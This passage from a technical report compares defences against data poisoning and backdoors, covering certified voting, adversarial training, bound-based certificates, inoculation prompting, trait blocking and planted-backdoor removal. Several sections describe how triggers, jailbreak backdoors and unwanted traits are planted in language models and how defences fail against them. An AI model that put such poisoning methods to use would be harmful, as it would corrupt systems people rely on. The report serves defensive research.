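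On CIFAR-10, DPA's certificates are small and it loses a lot of accuracy. The median certificate in this table is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The total training times are calculated here from Levine and Feizi's times per model.

| Models (k) | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Median certificate | Total training time |
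|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | none | 300 minutes |

Undefended models in the earlier comparisons reached about 94% on CIFAR-10, though with a different network. With k models, the largest possible certificate is k/2, so using more models should allow bigger certificates. But each model then has less data, only about 50 images with 1,000 models, and the votes become less decisive. DPA does much better on the easy task of recognising handwritten digits, where 1,200 models reached 95.9% accuracy with a median certificate of 448.

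Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. All the models share a feature extractor trained on the whole dataset without labels, and each model uses only the labels from its own part of the dataset. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version kept 89% accuracy and had a median certificate of 392 changed labels. The certificate wouldn't hold if an image were tampered with, because that image could affect every model through the shared extractor.

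In principle, DPA needs about as much training compute as a single model, since each example goes through only one model, the same number of times. The totals in the table rise with k because each training run has a fixed startup time, which is a large share of an 18-second run.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes, where the fixed time matters less. Training four models took 3.3 hours in total, compared with 3.4 hours for one model with the same architecture on the whole dataset.

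Predictions are more of a problem, because every input has to go through all k models. Wang and Feizi reduce the computation by making the networks narrower. The computation in most layers is proportional to the square of their width, so k networks that are each √k times narrower should together need about as much as one network of the original width. The saving was smaller in practice, partly because the final layer, which distinguishes 1,000 classes, doesn't shrink as quickly.

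The table compares DPA with a single wide network. The attacks put a black square in the middle of some training images and relabelled them. The large square was 16 pixels wide and appeared in 32 images, while the small one was a single pixel and appeared in 1,281.

| Models | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Clean accuracy | Attack success, large square | Attack success, single pixel |
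|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 52.5% | 70.3% | 67.4% |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds | 32.1% | 56.9% | 4.5% |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds | 23.6% | 50.6% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 18.3% | 22.5% | 0.4% |

DPA with 16 models took 45% less time to train than the single network, but it took nearly six times as long to classify images and was about two thirds less accurate. Accuracy fell less, from 97% to 83%, when a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100.

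As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi suggest setting k to the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples a model needs to do the task well. If a million images are available and 100,000 are enough, the developer can train about ten models. Training one model on a tenth of the data is a quick way to check whether that amount is enough.

With sixteen models, DPA can certify at most eight changes, so the attacks in the table made far more changes than the certificates cover. DPA still reduced their success because it divides the poison among the models, and some attacks stop working when the number of poisoned examples falls, even if their share of the data stays the same. Wang and Feizi call this "poisoning overfitting", and it resembles what Souly and colleagues found for language models. DPA would not have this advantage against Phantom Transfer, which depends on the share of poisoned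 examples, because each part of the data would contain about the same share as the full dataset.

When Wang and Feizi put a large square in 384 training images, each of the 16 models was trained on only about 24 of them. The attack succeeded 97% of the time, even though 32 such images had given a 70% success rate against a single network.

Later work has improved the certificates without removing the basic trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens them by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if its models learn from as little data as possible. If the conjecture is right, large improvements would have to come from models that need fewer examples rather than from better ways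 of counting votes.

### Training against simulated poison

Geiping and colleagues' own defence, adversarial training adapted to poisoned data, makes new poison for every batch:

1. It randomly splits the batch into images to poison and images to protect. In most tests, about three quarters went into the first group.
2. It picks a wrong label for the protected images and runs a shortened version of a known attack against the current model. The attack slightly alters the first group to try to make the model give the protected images the wrong label.
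3. It trains the model on both groups with their original labels, so the model learns to classify the protected images correctly despite the poison.

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew about it and prepared their poison on a model trained with it. Six targeted attacks succeeded 70% to 100% of the time on undefended models and 0% to 15% of the time on models trained against the same attack. The defence also worked against attacks not used in training. Training against one strong attack, Gradient Matching, kept the success rate of all six, and of a backdoor with a hidden trigger, at 10% or lower. Each result comes from only 20 trials.

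The main drawback is longer training time. For a network trained from scratch, the defence against Gradient Matching increased training time about 16-fold, from 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes, and reduced clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%. These results support Yang and colleagues' view that the method is impractical for standard training.

A developer may be able to spread the extra training time across several tasks by training one robust network with the defence and then quickly adapting it to each task. When Geiping and colleagues trained a network with the defence and then retrained only its last layer in the ordinary way on poisoned data, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 20% of the time. Using the defence for the last layer as well reduced this to 10%.

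Filters did better in that setting. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both stopped Bullseye Polytope completely, took 7 to 9 minutes and reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. The built-in defence took 40 minutes and reduced accuracy by more than 3 points. Geiping and colleagues had told the filters exactly how many images were poisoned, which a real developer wouldn't know, but the result is still some evidence against the claim that built-in defences save work.

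The filters failed against the visible patches described above, and a very simple form of the built-in defence did much better. The accuracy and time figures in this table come from the tests with the checkerboard:

| Defence | Attack success, checkerboard | Attack success, logo | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% | 17 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 68.6% | 83.9% | 77.3% | 23 minutes |
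| Activation clustering | 79.7% | 86.8% | 81.1% | 29 minutes |
| Practice with noise patches | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92.0% | 20 minutes |
| Practice with patches from other images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% | 17 minutes |
| Practice with optimised patches | 62.7% | 79.9% | 91.8% | 6 hours 8 minutes |

Pasting patches from one training image into another took no extra time and lost almost no accuracy. That is about the lowest overhead of any defence here, but the attack still succeeded a quarter of the time. Training with noise patches helped much more against the checkerboard, which is itself noise, than against the logo. Searching for the most harmful patch took six hours and barely helped. How well the method works therefore depends on how closely the practice poison resembles the attacker's, and a developer has to choose the practice poison without knowing what the attacker will do.

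### Bounding every model that training could produce

Adversarial training doesn't provide a certificate, and DPA needs many models to produce one. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), from Sosnin and colleagues, calculates certificates for a single model. It computes a region containing every set of weights an attacker could have caused by changing the data in some permitted way. If every model in that region gives the same prediction for an input, the attacker can't have changed that prediction.

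Suppose a model has one weight, the learning rate is 0.1, and training clips every gradient to between −1 and 1. In a batch of ten, replacing one example can change the average gradient by at most 0.2, which moves the weight by at most 0.02. AGT carries the whole range of possible weights into the next step. The gradients of the clean examples depend on the weight, so they also become ranges, and the range of possible weights can widen with every step.

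The calculated region may include models that no attacker could produce. AGT is therefore "sound but incomplete", meaning it never certifies an unsafe prediction but can fail to certify a safe one. Sosnin and colleagues also use mixed-integer programming, a more exact kind of optimisation, to shrink the region.

AGT can represent both attackers who make small changes to existing examples and those who insert anything they like. It measures how robust a given training procedure is without making the model more robust, so a developer could use it to test other built-in defences. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining it with voting methods such as DPA.

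### Certificates for generated text

DPA certifies one choice from a fixed list of classes, but a language model generates text one token at a time, and changing one token can change everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the voting method to text by having all the models vote on each token before any moves on to the next.

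They certify two properties. An answer is "stable" if the attacker can't change any of it, and "valid" if the attacker can't make the models produce a particular harmful answer. Validity is often more useful, since many changes in wording are harmless.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of an answer, with 12 for "You", 7 for "To", 1 for "First" and none for a harmful word. Switching three votes from "You" to "To" puts "To" ahead 10 to 9. Making the harmful word win takes seven switched votes, six from "You" and one from "To", which leaves it ahead of both by 7 to 6. The first word is therefore stable against two changes to the training data and valid against six.

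In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned language models to choose which software tool to use for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a model with about a billion parameters, 100 for each copy. The median certificate was 249, just below the theoretical maximum, so an attacker would have to change about 0.5% of the data to make the models call a different tool. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare this with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

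Training and deploying the 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics card. Answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because the card had to run the models one after another. A developer could cut the wait to 0.3 seconds by running the models in parallel, but each answer would still require 500 models' worth of computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

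The results were weaker for general conversation. Ghitu and Wicker used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train 20 copies of each of three language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. With the ordinary DPA certificate, an average of about six tokens were stable against one change to the data. Against nine changes, the average was half a token or less.

They conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, is substantially more secure than DPO. Their experiments don't really test this, because the task and the number of models differed between the two methods. They trained 500 models with supervised fine-tuning to choose among 150 tools, and 20 with DPO for open-ended conversation, so the largest possible certificates were 250 and 10, respectively.

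Voting also helped against an attack far beyond what the certificates cover. With 10% of the preference data poisoned to make a model mention a chosen subject after a trigger phrase, the worst attack success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the vote. Voting probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because each of the 20 models had only a twentieth as many training steps as the single model and so had less opportunity to learn anything from the data, including the backdoor.

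### What a certificate doesn't cover

A certificate shows that an answer is the same as it would have been with clean data, but the answer can still be wrong. The 50-model version of DPA gets 30% of CIFAR-10's test images wrong, and if all 50 models make the same mistake, the wrong answer receives the highest possible certificate.

The certified number may also be too small to matter. Nine changes on CIFAR-10 is far fewer than the 500 images that a targeted attack might use. An attack that exceeds the limit won't necessarily succeed, but the developer then has only test results to rely on, as with any uncertified defence.

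Certificates apply only to the data that the method divides up. In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, this was the fine-tuning data, and all the models started from the same pretrained model. If an attacker had poisoned the pretraining data, every fine-tuned model could inherit a backdoor, and they might all give the attacker's answer.

A certificate applies to one exact input, which limits its protection against backdoors even when it covers the right data. A certified prediction for a stop sign doesn't cover the same sign with a yellow sticker on it. The developer can calculate a new certificate for the picture with the sticker, but this shows only that the poison didn't change the prediction. Wang and Feizi point out that the protection assumes the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

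Certificates vary in strength from one input to the next, so a developer also has to decide what to do with answers whose certificates are weak. Ghitu and Wicker suggest highlighting the insecure parts of an answer, such as the details of a bank transfer, for the user to check by hand. This adds work for users, although the developer still avoids inspecting the training data.

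## Changing how language models learn from suspect data

Protecting a language model by training hundreds of models and combining their votes requires a lot of compute. Other built-in defences use a single model and change what it learns from suspect examples.

The simplest change is to stop training early. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, and it cut the effectiveness of their poison from 92.8% to 21.4% but made the model 4.5% less accurate. Early stopping takes less compute than ordinary training, and the developer doesn't need to know anything about the attack. But it can only help if the model learns its ordinary task faster than it learns the poison. In the image experiments in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, models usually learnt the poisoned images first, so stopping early would have kept the backdoor and reduced accuracy.

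Later methods try to block one unwanted behaviour and leave the rest of the training alone.

### Four ways to block a known trait

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared a filter with three built-in defences on the same poisoned data. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and Dolci, a public dataset for turning such models into assistants. Training on Dolci begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

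For the first stage, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite about 87,000 of 2.15 million answers to show an unwanted trait. For the second, they had it write 13,680 new pairs in which only the preferred answer showed the trait. They describe both sets as about 5% of the data, although 87,000 is closer to 4%. They poisoned both stages because DPO does not easily strengthen a behaviour that the model being trained rarely shows.

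They planted five traits this way. The table also shows how well a simple detector recognised each trait in whole answers, using the F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Trait | What the poisoned answers do | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin weave | Work the word "goblin" into explanations | 1.00 |
| Cheerfulness | Use an upbeat tone and exclamation marks | 0.96 |
| Conflict avoidance | Decline to take a position on contested questions | 0.97 |
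| Formality | Use stiff, bureaucratic language | 0.96 |
| Overconfidence | Make sweeping claims without any doubt | 0.97 |

These traits have no trigger, so they aren't backdoors. They are also visible in the poisoned answers, unlike the hidden preferences in Phantom Transfer.

The researchers built the detector by recording the model's internal activations on answers with the trait and on neutral answers, then subtracting the neutral average from the trait average. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space, and activations further along it suggest more of the trait.

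Token filtering scores every word in an answer against this direction and leaves only the highest-scoring words out of training. A developer could save the edited data and train other models on it, so token filtering is a form of sanitisation.

The other three methods are built-in defences. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompt, such as an instruction to use the word "goblin" three to six times. The developer removes the instruction when training ends. Activation steering similarly adds the trait's direction to the network's activations during training. Reward shaping penalises the trait by training the model to maximise r − λs instead of the original reward r, where s is the answer's trait score and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

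Pushing a model towards a trait during training can help prevent the model from learning it, because training changes a model less when the model already gives the answers in the data. If the instruction makes the model likely to mention goblins, the model can fit the poisoned answers without learning to mention goblins everywhere.

For each pair of answers, DPO computes Δ, the amount training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer minus the amount it has raised that of the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The pair's influence on the model's update is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ), which is 0.5 at the start of training, when Δ is 0.

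Blocking a trait effectively adds a term A to the loss, making it −log σ(βΔ + A). The more the trait accounts for the preference, the larger A is. If A is 3, the pair's initial gradient weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. If both answers show the trait equally, A is 0 and the pair affects training as much as before.

### What the comparison found

The poisoning worked. In the goblin experiment, the poisoned model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions. Bhalla and colleagues applied the four defences during the DPO stage and found that the defences could substantially reduce the planted traits, though the reduction varied by trait and method.

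Token filtering suited goblin weave best, because that trait consists of a particular word. It was less reliable for cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence, which are spread across a whole answer. For example, an answer can avoid taking a position without containing any evasive words. Inoculation prompting, activation steering and reward shaping suppressed these traits more consistently.

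This is evidence against filtering individual words, but not against filtering in general. The researchers didn't test a filter that removes whole examples, because with perfect labels it would be the same as ordinary training without the poison. Developers wouldn't have perfect labels, but the detector's scores suggest they could come close.

A filter would score an F1 of 0.96, for example, if it detected 96% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones in a test with equal numbers of each. It would then miss about 550 of the 13,680 poisoned preference pairs and discard roughly 9,800 of the 246,000 clean ones, reducing the poisoned share from 5.3% to 0.2%. These rates may be optimistic, since GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the poison and the examples used to build the detector.

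All four methods also required the developer to know which trait to block, because someone had to write an instruction asking for the trait or generate examples of it. A developer who can do that has most of what they need to build a filter, so the built-in defences saved little detection work in this experiment.

Bhalla and colleagues also propose a way to find unwanted traits before training. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, and check which features are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. For features across the whole dataset, their predictions closely matched the changes that DPO produced, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match). R² was only 0.58 for features tied to particular kinds of prompt, which often made up about 0.1% of the data.

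They didn't test whether this search would find the traits they had planted. The search also requires the developer to analyse the dataset and decide which of its patterns are unwanted, which is work that a built-in defence is supposed to avoid.

### Faults that nobody planted

The defences were less reliable against faults already in the Dolci data. Some of its preference pairs reward compliance with harmful requests, and training on them made models refuse fewer such requests. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently restored these refusals without also making the models refuse harmless requests.

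Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so Bhalla and colleagues left it out of those results. Activation steering also worked poorly at first, possibly because the model learned to bypass the change to its activations. It worked better when the researchers applied it to the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones.

Token filtering did much better against excessive formatting, such as bold text and emojis, which appears in a few identifiable tokens. Token filtering and reward shaping were the most effective methods against it. But blocking one kind of formatting often reduced others too, because the detectors partly responded to formatting in general.

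Rare behaviours tied to particular prompts were hardest to block. The researchers tried to prevent four, including flattery in answers about physics and made-up links in answers on sensitive topics. The best method reduced the behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the made-up links. Backdoors are also rare behaviours tied to particular prompts, so these results may be a better guide to how well the methods would block backdoors than the results for the five planted traits.

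### The side effects of inoculation

Inoculation prompting has two problems even when the developer knows which trait to block. The trait can still appear under prompts that don't ask for it, and the model may learn less of the behaviour the developer wants. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) traces both problems to adding the inoculation instruction to every training example, so that the model never sees the wanted behaviour on its own under an ordinary prompt.

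Researchers tested a remedy on six combinations of model and traits. In one, the training answers were in French, the wanted trait, and entirely in capitals, the unwanted one. In another, the answers used technical vocabulary correctly but gave harmful financial advice. About 95% of the original examples contained both traits, and 5% were clean.

The remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, adds the instruction only to the mixed examples. The clean examples get various other prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated text and instructions not to show the unwanted trait. The method also repeats the clean examples until they fill 25% of the training run, without changing the run's length. This shows the model that the wanted behaviour should continue when nobody asks for the unwanted one.

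Stratified inoculation reduced leakage of the unwanted trait in all six cases and preserved more of the wanted trait on average. In the three cases involving harmful advice, the models also gave fewer harmful answers to unrelated questions. Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the improvement. Ordinary inoculation did better when the researchers repeated those examples just as often, but still not as well as the stratified version.

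Inoculation depends on the same kind of contrast that Clarke and colleagues found could strengthen a backdoor. Clean examples without the inoculation instruction help confine the unwanted trait to prompts that contain the instruction. The instruction therefore becomes a backdoor trigger, and anyone who asks for the trait directly may still get it.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways to restrict this remaining access. First, they replaced the mixed answers with clean ones in some of the examples that carry the instruction. The trait weakened roughly in proportion, so replacing half of the mixed answers left about half of the effect. Second, they trained the model to show the trait only when the instruction came with a password, which a developer could strip from users' requests before they reach the model.

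These experiments also show that a built-in defence has a clear advantage over filtering when most of the data is mixed. Removing every mixed example would discard 95% of the data. Models trained only on the remaining 5% learnt much less of the wanted behaviour, and training them for longer badly damaged the quality of their answers in some cases. Models trained with stratified inoculation could still learn from the mixed examples.

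Most poisoning attacks don't put the developer in this position. If an attacker plants 250 documents among millions, the developer loses almost nothing by discarding them, provided a filter can find them.

### When the labels are wrong

Stratified inoculation still requires somebody to identify clean examples, but not all of them. The method reduced leakage even when only 1% of the examples were clean, as long as it repeated them often enough.

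When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put mixed examples in the clean group, the unwanted trait leaked substantially more. Putting clean examples in the inoculated group had little effect on leakage. A developer can therefore treat every doubtful example as mixed without losing good data, as a strict filter would, because the doubtful examples stay in training.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) makes a related argument for gradient masking. In this method, examples labelled as unwanted update only a reserved set of the model's weights, which the developer disables after training. In tests that removed one subject, such as biology, from what a model learnt, gradient masking offered a better trade-off than filtering when some of the labels were wrong. The hope is that unlabelled examples of the same material will also mostly update the reserved weights, whereas any example that a filter misses trains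 the whole model.

This work aimed to remove a capability, and a method that tolerates labelling mistakes doesn't necessarily withstand an attacker. Accidental mistakes fall on all sorts of examples, so the examples the labeller missed usually resemble ones it labelled correctly. An attacker can make every poisoned example look clean, leaving no correctly labelled poison for the method to learn from. No attacker caused the sorting errors in the inoculation experiments either. An attacker who knew about stratified inoculation would try to get poison into the clean group, where mistakes do the most harm and the method repeats every example.

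### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

All the methods for blocking a trait require the developer to know what the trait is. Two defences from 2026 are designed to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The developer plants another backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also disable the attacker's backdoor.

MB-Defense, the method in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, also works without the developer knowing what the attacker's backdoor does. The developer replaces 4% of the training data with examples containing four made-up triggers, each paired with its own string of random words. After training the model on this mixture, the developer takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and makes copies with the four triggers added. Further training raises the probability of the normal answer to each copy relative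 to the random words.

The tests used Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers, with 20% of the data poisoned. They covered four kinds of trigger and two attacker goals. The attacker aimed to make the model either insult users or refuse their requests. The table gives averages over the eight combinations, calculated for this report from the individual results. "Clean accuracy" is the share of ordinary instructions that the model answered properly, judged by GPT-4o. Models trained on clean data had a clean accuracy of 57.8% (Llama2-7B) and 90.4% (Qwen3-8B).

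| Defence | Attack success, Llama2-7B | Clean accuracy, Llama2-7B | Attack success, Qwen3-8B | Clean accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 45.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 128 clean examples | 72.3% | 49.3% | 46.9% | 84.9% |
| Fine-mixing | 49.3% | 52.5% | 18.0% | 86.7% |
| MB-Defense | 1.4% | 52.8% | 0.5% | 79.8% |

Fine-mixing replaces half of the poisoned model's weights with weights from a clean model, then fine-tunes the result. MB-Defense was far better at stopping attacks and doesn't need a clean model. But on Qwen3-8B it was about 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the other two defences, and more than 10 points less accurate than a model trained on clean data.

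Some evidence suggests that the planted and attacking backdoors merge. After the first stage, the developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the developer's random words. The two kinds of trigger also changed the model's activations in ways that overlapped far more than chance would explain.

The number of planted triggers turned out to be critical. These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, when the attacker's goal was to make it insult users:

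| Planted triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Fixed sentence | Rewritten style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

With six triggers, the defence failed against every attack. The paper's explanation is that too much variety teaches the model to respond specially to anything unusual in a prompt, including the attacker's trigger. A developer who doesn't know that trigger would have no direct way to tell that they had planted too many. Clean accuracy gives only a weak warning, since it was 65% to 69% with six triggers and 69% to 72% with two, when the defence worked. The right number of triggers might also differ for another model or poisoning rate.

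### When the developer knows the attacker's goal

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger. Most of its tests involve jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The developer plants a "dummy" backdoor with the same goal, then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger.

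The training data contained 20,000 ordinary examples, 200 examples from the attacker, 200 with the dummy trigger and some refusals. Training on another 200 examples removed the dummy backdoor. The table shows the attacker's success rate after the first stage and after the removal stage.

| Model | Inserted string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.8% → 1.0% | 89.9% → 2.0% | 69.7% → 0.0% |
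| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.8% → 2.0% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 70.7% → 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 80.8% → 1.0% | 83.8% → 1.0% | 51.5% → 0.0% |

Scores for general helpfulness stayed about the same or rose slightly. Each attack success rate comes from a single run with 99 test prompts, so 1% means the attack succeeded on one prompt. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. This test doesn't show whether the answer was harmful.

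The method also works on a finished model, though in those tests Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Iwahana and colleagues used this setting to check whether the dummy backdoor was necessary, and found that refusal training alone doesn't explain the results. When they fine-tuned poisoned Llama models on examples of refusals without first planting the dummy backdoor, the three attacks still succeeded 58%, 88% and 24% of the time, compared with 1%, 7% and 2% when they planted it.

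The proposed explanation is that backdoors with the same goal use similar mechanisms inside the model, whatever their triggers. The researchers tested this by comparing the directions in which different triggers changed the model's activations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, and triggers of different types scored 0.6 to 0.8.

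The defence failed when the dummy backdoor's goal differed from the attacker's. A dummy that made the model insult users barely weakened a jailbreak backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's goal might have to plant several dummies, which would take more compute and could make the model less useful.

This failure is hard to reconcile with the success of MB-Defense, which used strings of random words to remove backdoors that caused insults and refusals. Those backdoors replace a normal answer to a harmless request, and MB-Defense may have worked because its second stage teaches the model to give the normal answer. A jailbreak backdoor has to switch off the model's tendency to refuse, and examples of ordinary answers may not restore that tendency. Neither paper tests this explanation. MB-Defense has not been tested against a jailbreak backdoor, so its success against two simpler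 goals is weak evidence that it works whatever the attacker's goal.

Both methods also need testing against attackers who know about them. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that such an attacker might build a backdoor that changes the model's activations in an unusual direction, so removing the dummy would leave the backdoor intact. They find that removing one dummy can also remove three jailbreak backdoors at once, whereas *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* leaves attacks with several triggers to future work.

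Like *P2P*, both defences add examples with the developer's own triggers and leave the attacker's poisoned examples in the data. Neither identifies those examples or produces a cleaned dataset.

### Comparing two views of an image

Models that take both images and text can learn backdoors triggered by something in an image. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal. It relies on backdoor responses varying less than normal ones. A small change to an image often alters the wording of an ordinary description, but a backdoored model tends to repeat the attacker's fixed response as long as the trigger still works.

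During training, the defence makes a second version of every image by covering, replacing or inserting a small patch. The model processes both versions with the same text, and the defence adds three terms to the usual loss:

1. The first keeps the model's internal representations of the two images similar, by penalising the squared distance between them. This discourages the model from relying on one small region, where a trigger might be.
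2. The second pushes the probabilities of the output words for the two images apart, to prevent the model from learning a fixed response.
3. The third controls how spread out those probabilities are, so that the second term doesn't ruin ordinary answers.

The first two terms work against each other, since one encourages similar representations and the other encourages different outputs. Rigid answers also aren't always a bad sign. If a user asks how many people are in a photograph, the answer should stay the same when a patch covers part of the sky. The method therefore depends on balancing the terms well, and the best balance may vary with the task.

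Fang and colleagues tested the defence on three models, two tasks and six attacks. They report that it consistently reduced attack success rates with only a small loss of quality on ordinary inputs. They designed it for poisoning rates of around 5% or less, where a training batch may contain one poisoned example or none.

The developer doesn't know which images are poisoned, so the defence has to process two versions of every image. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training, adding about as much as the extra training run that spectral signatures requires.

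## Adding up the overhead: does a built-in defence save anything?

For a developer who trains one model, a built-in defence that doubles the compute adds about as much overhead as a filter that needs one extra training run. With a second model, the filter adds less overhead in total, because the developer can reuse the cleaned dataset but has to run the built-in defence again.

### Counting training runs

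Suppose sanitising a dataset costs S, an ordinary training run costs T, and a built-in defence multiplies the cost of each run by m. Training K models costs S + KT with the filter and KmT with the built-in defence, so the filter is cheaper once

K > S / ((m − 1)T).

In Zhao and Wressnegger's measurements on CIFAR-10, for example, an ordinary training run took 0.52 hours. If the filter needs one extra run, as spectral signatures roughly does, S is also 0.52 hours. HARVEY added 0.43 hours to each run, so the filter adds less time in total from the second run onward (0.52/0.43 ≈ 1.2). ABL added only 0.04 hours per run, so it and the filter have added the same total time after 13 runs, and the filter adds less from the fourteenth.

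The figure for ABL is very sensitive to rounding. The times are given to two decimal places, so the true break-even could fall anywhere from the eleventh run to the eighteenth. The break-even also depends on the dataset. On the traffic-sign photographs, ABL added 0.13 hours to a 0.42-hour run, and the filter would take less total time from the fourth run. D-ST and DBD add more than the length of a whole training run on every dataset, so the filter takes less time than either from the first run.

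A developer can pass 14 runs just by trying five learning rates on each of three networks, which takes 15. ABL may also need tuning, and trying all six settings that Zhao and Wressnegger used would add 2.8 hours, more than five times as long as the filter takes.

Some filters also take much less time than a full training run. The text-classifier filter in *SCOUT* (2025) trains a small probe model on part of the data, which added 19% to 32% to the training time (24% on average). A filter that added 24% on CIFAR-10 would take 0.12 hours. That is less than HARVEY adds to a single run, and over four or more runs it would add less time in total than ABL. This is only a rough guide, because the percentages come from small language models and two attacks.

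### Reusing the dataset that HARVEY cleans

HARVEY produces a cleaned dataset, so the developer doesn't have to find the poison again for each model. Finding it takes 0.53 hours, and each training run on the remaining images takes 0.42 hours. The table compares the total hours for different numbers of models.

| Method | 1 model | 2 models | 5 models | 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.52 | 1.04 | 2.60 | 7.28 |
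| Filter costing one extra run | 1.04 | 1.56 | 3.12 | 7.80 |
| ABL | 0.56 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 7.84 |
| HARVEY, repeated for each model | 0.95 | 1.90 | 4.75 | 13.30 |
| HARVEY, reusing the cleaned dataset | 0.95 | 1.37 | 2.63 | 6.41 |

Reusing the dataset cuts HARVEY's total for 14 models by more than half. The total falls below that of ordinary training because each run uses fewer images. Other filters would get some of the same benefit, but the filter's row in the table doesn't include it. The saving would be smaller if there were little poison to remove.

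If the cleaned dataset is reused, HARVEY's one-off overhead is 0.53 hours, almost the same as the assumed filter's 0.52. HARVEY is then a sanitisation pipeline in practice, so its low overhead is no evidence that built-in defences save time. Reuse also carries a risk, because a few leftover poisoned images that are harmless to one model might harm another. Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY on several kinds of network, but they don't report whether a dataset cleaned with one is safe for training another.

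### Putting a price on lost accuracy

ABL looks much less attractive once lost accuracy is counted. In the tests with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it reduced average clean accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. Spectral signatures lost about 2 points in Yang and colleagues' tests, roughly 3.2 points less than ABL, though those tests used a different attack.

Suppose the developer would accept six more minutes (0.1 hours) of computing to gain one point of accuracy. ABL's extra loss of 3.2 points then counts as 0.32 hours per model. Adding the 0.04 hours of training time gives 0.36, and 0.52/0.36 is 1.4, so the filter has the lower total from the second run instead of the fourteenth. Six minutes per point is a low figure for a model that people will use, because 3.2 points is 32,000 additional mistakes over a million predictions.

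ABL and HARVEY can be compared using results from the same study. ABL takes 23 minutes less than HARVEY for a single model but is 4.9 points less accurate, so it is the better choice only if saving about five minutes of computing matters more than a point of accuracy.

### The cost when nothing is wrong

Most published accuracy losses were measured on poisoned models, but a defence can reduce accuracy whether or not the data is poisoned. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measures the loss in both cases using BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. It runs the same defences on poisoned models and on matching "twins", whose training data contained at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor.

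If p is the probability that the data is poisoned, the expected loss of accuracy is

(1 − p) × (loss on a clean model) + p × (loss on a poisoned model).

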